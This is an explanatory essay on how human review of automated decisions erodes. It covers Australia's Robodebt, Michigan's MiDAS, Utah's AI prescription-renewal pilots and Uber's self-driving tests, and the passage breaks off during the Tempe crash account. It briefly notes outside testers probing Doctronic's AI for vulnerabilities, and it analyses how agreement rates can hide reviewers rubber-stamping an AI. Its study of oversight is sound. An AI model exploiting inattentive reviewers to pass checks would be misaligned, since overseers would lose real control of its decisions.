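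An officer first checked the file, then asked the recipient for payslips. If the payslips didn't arrive or didn't resolve the question, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, and entered the pay for each fortnight into a debt calculator. Centrelink's guidelines let officers spread a year's income evenly across the fortnights only after they had tried every other way of finding the real figures.

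The government did not investigate the other 280,000 discrepancies because doing so would have cost too much. Some overpayments went unrecovered as a result, but uninvestigated discrepancies did not harm recipients. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy was instead treated as a debt unless someone explained it.

Centrelink made the change in stages. From 1 July 2015, officers still calculated each debt but no longer asked employers for records. If the recipient didn't answer a letter within 21 days, the officer averaged the tax office's figure. Officers handled 100,000 discrepancies this way. In July 2016 the agency tested an online system on about 1,000 people, and in September it introduced the system in full. Software now sent the letters, averaged the figures and issued the debt notices. An officer saw a case mainly when the software could not process a recipient's answer.

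### How averaging creates a debt

Income averaging means dividing the income an employer reported by the number of fortnights in the period the employer gave:

assumed fortnightly income = reported income ÷ fortnights in the reported period

A person might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose the job and live on benefits until June. They earn A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the last 13. If the employer reports the whole financial year as the period of employment, the formula spreads the A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each. The person truthfully declared no income for the second half of the year, but now appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight.

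The size of the false debt depends on how fast the benefit shrinks as income rises. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$5,850. Centrelink automatically added a 10% penalty, so it would demand A$6,435 from someone who owed nothing.

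Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the reported period. Glenn notes that it sometimes worked in the recipient's favour. But people often claim benefits because their work is irregular, and the law based their entitlement on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

Deanna Amato, a local government employee in Victoria, had claimed benefits as a student. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes how Centrelink averaged her income for 2011–12, sent eight letters to an address she had left, and raised a debt of A$2,754. She learned of it when the government took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she went to court, Centrelink contacted her former employer and her bank, as an officer would have done before 2015, and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

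### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme reports in its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, while from September 2016 the system sent out 20,000 letters a week. Centrelink planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, about 39 times the old number, which would have required 39 times the staff at the old standard of review. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme, so the savings depended on leaving out the officers' reviews.

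The agency had reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases, because only about 40% of recipients in its 2015 pilots got in touch after the first letter. By late January 2017, Centrelink had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. Only about 2% of people in the pilots had appealed, but a low appeal rate is weak evidence of accuracy when people don't understand how their debts were calculated. Of the first eight appeals that Centrelink finished reviewing, it changed the debt in five and cancelled it in two, though most of the corrections were small.

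The latest totals come from Beach (2026), the judge who approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion, an average of about A$4,070 a person, and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 people. In 2020 it promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million. The new settlement, approved in June 2026, adds as much as A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the abandoned debts and the two settlements.

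About 125,000 people will receive the new compensation, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Most of those who paid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. The last payments are due in July 2028. Beach writes that many documented deaths are connected to a Robodebt, and the settlement covers people who became mentally ill after losing someone close to them this way.

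Removing the officers doesn't explain all of these losses. Centrelink also moved the burden of proof to recipients, asked about pay from as much as five years earlier, and expanded its reviews from the riskiest discrepancies to nearly all of them, although real overpayments were probably rarer among the added cases. But an officer who had to obtain payroll records would have limited the damage from each change, because Centrelink could not have issued a debt until someone had seen evidence for it.

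### The lawyers, the ombudsman and the tribunal

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, sent ministers a proposal that mentioned the need for new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, approved further work on it on 20 February. By early March, the version meant for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging, and it stated that the way Centrelink assessed income would not change and that no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

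By the end of 2016, newspapers were carrying many stories of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The ombudsman's office began an investigation and asked about the law. Social Services supplied a new internal opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, and handed over the 2014 advice only when pressed. It said Centrelink had since changed the proposal so that recipients could correct the figures. The Royal Commission found this untrue, because recipients had always been able to correct them.

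In his April 2017 report, Glenn criticised the letters, the website and the lack of help. On the central question of accuracy, he was satisfied that the debts were correct given the information Centrelink had when it made each decision. But Centrelink had less information because it had stopped asking employers for it. By that standard, an agency could make its decisions easier to defend by collecting less information. Glenn also pointed out that about 20% of recipients who made contact owed nothing, the same share as under the old process, and that critics were wrong to call this an error rate. The figure excluded people who never replied, who were the most exposed to averaging.

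Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Centrelink improved the letters, added a telephone number and sent more complicated cases to officers. It also had to hire many temporary staff to answer enquiries. People were therefore involved in the process again by 2017, but the staff answering questions about a debt did not have to establish that it existed. The agency kept raising debts from averages alone when recipients supplied no better evidence.

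Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, repeatedly cancelled debts because an average was not evidence of what someone had earned. Centrelink should have either appealed or changed its practice. Instead, it corrected the debt of each person who complained and went on averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find them. One decision reached Social Services in 2018 and led it to consult a law firm, Clayton Utz. That August, the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit the calculation. The department never asked for a final version.

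The advice, the investigation and the tribunal's rulings were all checks by people with legal training, and at least two of the three found the fault. None could stop the scheme unless the departments running it cooperated.

### The Amato case and the Royal Commission

Two people took Centrelink to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt. The agency recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady.

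Amato's case continued after the government recalculated her debt. On 19 November 2019, a week after her lawyers filed their arguments, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. It conceded the case on 25 November, and two days later the court made orders, agreed by both sides, confirming that her debt was unlawful. Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal, wrote that legal experts had explained the flaws three years earlier (Carney, 2019).

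How long the scheme took to stop depends on where one starts counting.

| Event | Date | Time until 19 November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers first question averaging | Late 2014 | About 5 years |
| Officers stop asking employers for records | 1 July 2015 | 4 years and 4½ months |
| The online system starts in full | September 2016 | About 3 years and 2 months |
| Newspapers report false debts widely | December 2016 | Nearly 3 years |
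| Clayton Utz sends its draft advice | August 2018 | About 15 months |
| The Solicitor-General advises | September 2019 | About 2 months |

The public learned of the false debts within about three months of the full launch, so most of the delay in ending the scheme came after that. The government ended it quickly once it faced a court case it expected to lose.

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, and Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported on 7 July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address the failures described above. It recommended that departments attach any legal advice about the need for legislation to the proposals they send to Cabinet, that civil servants have a legal duty to assist the ombudsman, and that the tribunal's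 successor publish significant welfare decisions. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The US state of Michigan had earlier removed human checks from MiDAS, its system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back as far as 2007. Michigan stopped making computer-only decisions a month after Centrelink's officers stopped asking employers for records.

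The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud accusations made by computer alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). It had also overturned 6,872 of 14,454 accusations, or 47.5%, in cases that the computer had flagged but staff had also handled, according to interim results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

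The figures don't establish that human involvement halved the errors, because nobody assigned cases to staff at random. The agency says the second group's cases also involved contact with the claimant (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017), so the benefit may have come from the claimant's answer as much as from the employee's judgement.

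The review also looked only at accusations that had gone out. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) specifies that these were cases with a penalty and no appeal. False alarms that employees recognised and dropped were never counted, so the published error rate of 47.5% for staff accusations doesn't show what share of false alarms staff caught. Suppose staff received the same mix as the computer, with 93 false alarms and 7 real frauds in every 100 cases. For 47.5% of their accusations to be false, they must have dropped about 87 of the 93 false alarms, a catch rate of 93%. But if staff received cases in which fraud was more common, they could have dropped nothing, a catch rate of zero, and still had the same 47.5% error rate.

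The second rate does show that having an employee on the case didn't reliably prevent errors, since nearly half of the accusations were still wrong. In 72% of the ones it reversed, the agency had averaged a claimant's quarterly wages, much as Centrelink averaged yearly income. An employee who accepts an averaged figure repeats the computer's mistake, like a Cigna doctor who saw only the codes. In both countries, the useful part of the human check was obtaining a fact that the computer didn't have.

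Reports conflict on the final reversal rate. MIRS gives nearly 70% across 62,784 cases, while Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives 85% for the same review. The lower figure fits the two earlier rates better, since the overall rate would reach 85% only if computers alone had decided about four in five cases. The state refunded more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000 and reported a further $20 million settlement after a wait of nearly nine years.

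### What a date and names made possible

Because Robodebt had a beginning, an end and a defining rule, the government could work out whom to repay. It searched its records for debts based wholly or partly on averaging and refunded them, without asking each person to prove that an officer had been careless. An insurer whose doctors gradually stopped reading files over ten years could not tell in which year the reviews became worthless or which denials to reopen.

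The government could also stop the practice with one announcement. The old procedure was on record, and after only four years officers still knew how to ask an employer for payroll data, as they showed in Amato's case.

Written records made it possible to hold individuals to account, within limits. Investigators could compare the February 2015 proposal with the March version and ask who had removed the warning. Documents that the Royal Commission published supported a new claim of misfeasance, which alleged that five senior officials had knowingly or recklessly acted outside their powers. The claim led to the larger settlement, but the parties settled before any court decided whether it was true. Beach considered the case against the officials stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known.

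The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they made would not be admissible in a criminal trial. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services. The Royal Commission had, however, concluded that Morrison failed to make an obvious inquiry and so allowed Cabinet to be misled.

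The decision was hard to recognise at the time, though having a clear date made it easy to investigate afterwards. Officials had told Cabinet that the new method involved no change. Each recipient saw only their own case, and the debt notice didn't explain the calculation. The people best placed to see the pattern worked for the departments that had promised the savings, and the outside bodies depended on those departments for information.

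The first stage of the scheme attracted the least attention. For more than a year from July 2015, officers calculated debts by hand, without the payroll records they needed to tell whether the debts were real. An inspector checking whether a person had made each decision would have found that one had. Widespread criticism began only after September 2016, when a computer began calculating the debts and the number of letters rose to 20,000 a week.

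## Utah's licence for AI to renew prescriptions

In January 2026, the US state of Utah began letting an AI system process prescription renewals for people with chronic illnesses. Under the plan, doctors approve every renewal at first, then check fewer as evidence accumulates. Robodebt's officials told Cabinet that nothing would change, whereas Utah announced its plan in a press release, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and published the contract. Anyone can therefore examine what evidence the state would accept before letting doctors stop checking renewals.

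### The sandbox and the contract

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah can waive some of its own rules through a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator suspends particular rules for one company for a limited time and monitors the results. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. Zach Boyd, the office's director, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that companies in any industry can apply if current law forbids their product or leaves its status unclear.

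Doctronic is a start-up whose chatbot answers health questions and whose doctors see patients by video. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months, lets the company's AI authorise prescription renewals itself. The state's licensing division promises to take no enforcement action over these renewals, and it won't discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. As at Cigna, a doctor's name may appear on a decision that the doctor never examined, but here the state has agreed to it, and the pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system.

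The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as birth control. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The office's May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but in it the office proposed that patients on three blood thinners have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the medical board, the office reported that one drug had been removed from the list.

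### How a renewal proceeds

A patient opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network of pharmacy records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. A chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit medical guidelines, the system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

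Complicated or contradictory cases go to a doctor who works with Doctronic. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one.

The system normally works without the patient's full medical record. The office concedes in its memorandum that pharmacy records may not show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug, and that such gaps matter most in chronic illness. But it points out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny either. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited review of each one, and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill without asking a prescriber. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why.

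If the doctor handling renewal requests barely reads them, replacing that doctor loses little, and a chatbot that asks every patient about side effects might be more careful. But the agreement doesn't require anyone to review a matching group of ordinary renewals, so the pilot may never show which method is safer.

### Three stages of review

The agreement sets out the stages by number of patients:

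1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI passed to doctors.

The agreement's first stage refers only to the first 250 patients, but Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, put it at 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, so the reported rule would require at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. Doctronic may be following a stricter rule than the one it signed.

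When the second stage begins, the share of the AI's approvals that doctors review before renewal drops from 100% to zero. Doctors still review every case afterwards, which has some value. A doctor who spots a mistake two days into a 90-day supply can phone the patient and prevent most of the remaining doses.

Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with its AI, but its agreement with Utah doesn't set a rate that the AI must reach to complete a stage. Utah's later agreements do set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's AI may renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must pass a patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy. In October 2026, Utah also let Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions, for acne, on conditions that the company described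 in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Issue first prescriptions for acne |
| A doctor approves each case beforehand | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
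| A doctor reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Review after that | 5–10% a month | A random sample each month | 10% a month, plus every side effect or escalation |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95%, with no serious adverse events |

Legion's limits allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Nolla also needs the state's written approval to advance.

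*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists a fourth pilot, from August AI, and the state asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 further proposals. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of "scope creep". She expects that once people have accepted an AI system, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it got at the start. The state gave Nolla permission to start acne treatment nine months after stressing that Doctronic would only continue existing treatment. This gives Mello's worry some support, although acne is low-risk.

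### The first five months

Utah published early results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

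At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. Doctors would accept about 655 of those recommendations and question about 65. The AI would escalate the other 280 requests, and doctors would consider about 193 of those escalations justified. The doctors and the AI would therefore agree on about 848 cases, or 85%. In the second stage, the 65 questioned renewals would go to the pharmacy before a doctor could ask for the missing information.

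A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and usually agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. But the second review could only raise the acceptance rate from the first doctor's 91%, because the second doctor saw none of the renewals that the first had accepted, and might have questioned some of them.

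The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the company has a commercial interest in high agreement, which lets it stop paying for a review of every case. The state has begun an independent evaluation. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no count. If the sample included 100 recommended renewals, the long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%.

An earlier status report from the office, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

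Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. These are the hardest cases for the AI, so a more permissive version would be riskier than the one doctors had been checking, and their agreement with the old version would be weak evidence that the new one was safe.

The pilot has moved more slowly than Doctronic hoped. In July the company expected to begin fully automated renewals soon, but about seven months after the launch Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage. Either few people had used the system, or the state was still requiring doctors to approve renewals after the 250th patient. The original 12-month term ended in late October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but as of December it is unclear whether Utah granted it or whether doctors still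 approve every renewal.

### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose the first stage ended with 250 renewals and no errors. The AI might still make errors, because a run of good cases can happen by luck. If it makes an error in a share *p* of cases, independently each time, the chance of seeing none in 250 is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate still possible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

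(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

Dividing three by the number of cases gives almost the same answer. If the system renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, an error rate of 1.2% would mean about 1,200 errors. Another 1,000 error-free cases in the second stage would lower the limit to 0.24%, or about 240 errors a year.

This is useful evidence against common mistakes but weak evidence against rare, serious ones. If one renewal in 10,000 caused serious harm, about ten people would be seriously harmed in every 100,000 renewals a year. At that rate, a sample of 250 cases would include no serious harm 97.5% of the time, and a sample of 1,250 would include none 88% of the time. Ruling out that rate at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 cases without serious harm.

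The calculation also treats all renewals as alike. The first 250 patients average little more than one for each of the 190 drugs. If one renewal in 500 were for flecainide, there would be a 61% chance that the first 250 included none, in which case the doctors would learn nothing about how the AI handles that drug. Early users may also differ from later ones, and the office acknowledges that it doesn't know how people select themselves into the pilot.

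Monthly sampling would usually miss a rare error because it covers only 5–10% of renewals. Most serious mistakes would come to light only if pharmacists noticed them or patients complained. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but a patient who has a stroke may not connect it with a renewal two months earlier.

There is a reason for a regulator to test AI on 30,000 renewals, even though this is a higher standard than newly licensed doctors have to meet. A flaw in a single AI system can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients.

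### Agreement and rubber-stamping

Finding no errors in 250 cases limits the error rate to 1.2% only if the reviewing doctors would have noticed every error. If they catch only half, the limit is about 2.4%, and if they catch one in ten, it is about 12%. Utah treats high agreement between the doctors and the AI as evidence that the doctors' review is no longer needed, but doctors who approved everything without checking would also agree with the AI. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic's experiment showed that this rate is little evidence of whether they are checking the requests.

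The table uses invented numbers for 250 recommended renewals and assumes that doctors object only to bad ones.

| | Bad renewals | Stopped by the doctor | Agreement | Over 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, attentive doctor | 3 | 3 | 98.8% | Yes |
| Poor AI, attentive doctor | 10 | 9 | 96.4% | No |
| Poor AI, inattentive doctor | 10 | 1 | 99.6% | Yes |

The poor AI gets the best score of the three because its reviewer has stopped reading. A pass mark such as Legion's therefore works only if somebody has checked the reviewers. A company that employs the reviewers gains nothing by making them stricter.

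Doctronic's 91% agreement rate is in one way more reassuring than 99% would be, because doctors who question one renewal in eleven are evidently not approving everything. According to the state's presentation, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors judging separately agree about nine times in ten, an AI as good as either of them should agree with them about as often. A score over 98% might then mean that the reviewers, who see the AI's answer first, are deferring to it. Psychiatric renewals may be easier to agree on than Doctronic's wide range of drugs, and Legion may count disagreements differently, but deference could still help Legion reach its pass mark.

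To tell whether doctors agree with the AI or defer to it, the state could have them decide before they see its recommendation, as the physicians in the dermatology experiment did. It could also plant unsafe renewals to test whether doctors catch them, and record how long each review takes.

Nolla's first stage suggests another method, because two doctors review each case independently. The overlap between the problems they find gives an estimate of how many both missed:

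estimated total problems = (found by doctor A × found by doctor B) ÷ found by both

If one doctor finds eight problems, the other finds six, and four are the same, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. Together they found ten, so they both missed about two, and the first doctor caught roughly 67% of the total and the second 50%. The real number missed is probably higher, because some problems are hard for any doctor to see. The method also fails if both doctors find nothing, because the AI could be excellent or the doctors could be approving its work without reading it.

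None of these tests would reveal an error caused by missing information. The published 91% is the share of renewals that doctors considered appropriate based on what the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a bleeding ulcer, even an attentive doctor reading the chatbot's notes may approve the blood thinner. Only someone who obtains the medical record or follows up with the patient could find the error, much as Centrelink's officers found real overpayments by asking employers for payroll data. The 9% of renewals for which doctors wanted more information may be the most useful result so far, because in those cases doctors noticed what the AI had not collected.

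### The medical board's demand

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

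The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Officials promised to require consistent safety before moving to the second stage and invited the board to examine the data with them.

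The reply answered the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it was a poor answer to the board's main objection, because the later stages would end the assessment by a doctor that the board considered necessary and the state cited as its safeguard. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen similarly warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

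The state also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. At a public meeting on 21 May, the members present, including two who had not signed, ratified the letter unanimously, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The state didn't suspend the pilot, but it tightened some of the terms, and Boyd has since set up a joint working group with the board. In October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that Utah was bringing in outside evaluators along with the new pilots.

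### Liability and the FDA

The agreement leaves patients free to sue if they are harmed, but Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Mello said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled who is liable for an AI system's medical mistakes, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case.

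It is also unsettled whether Utah had the authority to approve the system on its own. In the United States, states oversee medical professionals, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical technology, including AI that directly affects care. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine and therefore for the state to oversee. Some experts think it falls under the FDA's authority, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

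Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a national system for licensing medical AI, with standards comparable to those for doctors. Utah's officials have outlined a similar system in which the FDA would evaluate an AI's training and the state would then monitor it through a "digital residency". For now, Utah sets the terms alone, but it can waive only state rules. Its agreement with Doctronic would therefore offer no protection if the FDA decided to regulate the company's AI as a medical device.

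## Uber's self-driving tests: one breach caught in a week, one decline missed

Utah agreed in advance to let an AI system work with less human review. In December 2016, the ride-hailing company Uber sent self-driving cars onto the streets of San Francisco without first getting the testing permit that California requires. The state stopped the cars within a week. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee who was supposed to watch the road was looking down at her phone. The same division of Uber ran both tests, mostly with the same model of Volvo and always with someone in the driver's seat, so the two cases allow a fairly close comparison between an open breach of a rule and a decline in supervision.

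The San Francisco launch resembled a defection because a single company decided, on a known date, to operate without a permit that its competitors had obtained. It was not a full defection, because Uber kept a person in every car.

### Whether a watched car is autonomous

California's Vehicle Code defines an autonomous vehicle as a car with built-in technology that can drive it "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The law excludes driver assistance, such as lane keeping and automatic emergency braking.

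Fortune (2016) reported that Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving work, argued that Uber's cars did not meet the definition because they still needed someone to monitor them. He also asked why Uber needed a permit when Tesla's Autopilot did not, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Defies DMV's Order To Cease Self-Driving Car Program In San Francisco*.

The wording gives the argument some support, since a car that regularly needs a person to take over arguably can't drive without monitoring. But companies test cars because the cars aren't yet reliable. If having a person watch exempted a car, the testing rules would cover almost only cars that no longer needed testing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also plainly expected people in the cars, since one purpose of its permits was to ensure that companies trained their test drivers.

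The comparison with Tesla was weak too. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the Tempe crash, classes Autopilot as driver assistance, whereas Uber's system did all the driving on a mapped route, including turning, changing lanes and stopping at traffic lights.

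### Seven days in San Francisco

Uber opened the service to customers on Wednesday 14 December. The same day, the DMV wrote to tell the company that the service was illegal and had to stop. In the letter, printed in Quartz's *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016), the DMV noted that 20 other companies had permits, covering 130 vehicles. On Friday, Levandowski told reporters that the cars would stay on the road. That day, two lawyers in the state Attorney General's office threatened to seek a court order against Uber (Neri and Tigno, *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, 2016).

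On the following Wednesday, 21 December, the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying it had issued them improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). Uber suspended the test the same day and gave the revocation as its reason (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*). A court would have had to decide what the definition meant before it could rule against Uber. The state didn't need a ruling, because every car needs a registration and the DMV could withdraw one itself.

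Uber had also made the breach easy to find by announcing it. Uber said the cars had already been on San Francisco's roads for a few weeks, but the DMV learned of the programme only on 12 December, according to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*. The state therefore acted within a week of the public launch, but weeks after the first drive.

The DMV later closed the gap Uber had tried to use. In its 2018 rules, it rewrote the definition of a test vehicle to include cars that need continuous human supervision (California DMV, 2018). California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), proposed that January, provides that having a person monitor the car does not affect whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle.

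### From two operators to one

During the dispute, Uber warned that it might take its cars to friendlier places, according to KQED's *Uber to State*. It then moved them to Arizona, and by March 2018 its Tempe centre had 40 test cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors.

At first, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It had installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and using one operator per car let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that some other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two operators per car.

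The NTSB found that removing the second operator took away a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. Even with the tablet, an operator sometimes had to look away from the road to make a note. The second operator could also have spotted a hazard, and their presence reminded the driver to do the job. A colleague would probably have objected to the driver watching a television show on a phone.

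Uber could still check on its operators through a driver-facing camera in each car. Managers told investigators that they checked the recordings at random, but conceded that they did so infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber could not document how often it checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Since most checks followed a report, the 18 cases don't show how common phone use was.

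Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched a recording of the operator before the Tempe crash. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The award criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which Uber could judge without measuring whether she watched the road.

Each supervisor had about 16 operators and could have checked ten minutes of video from each of them every week in less than three hours.

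### The trip on 18 March 2018

The car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, which the operator had completed 73 times in autonomous mode. It had been on public roads for about 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. The NTSB calculated from the video that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A streaming service's records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip.

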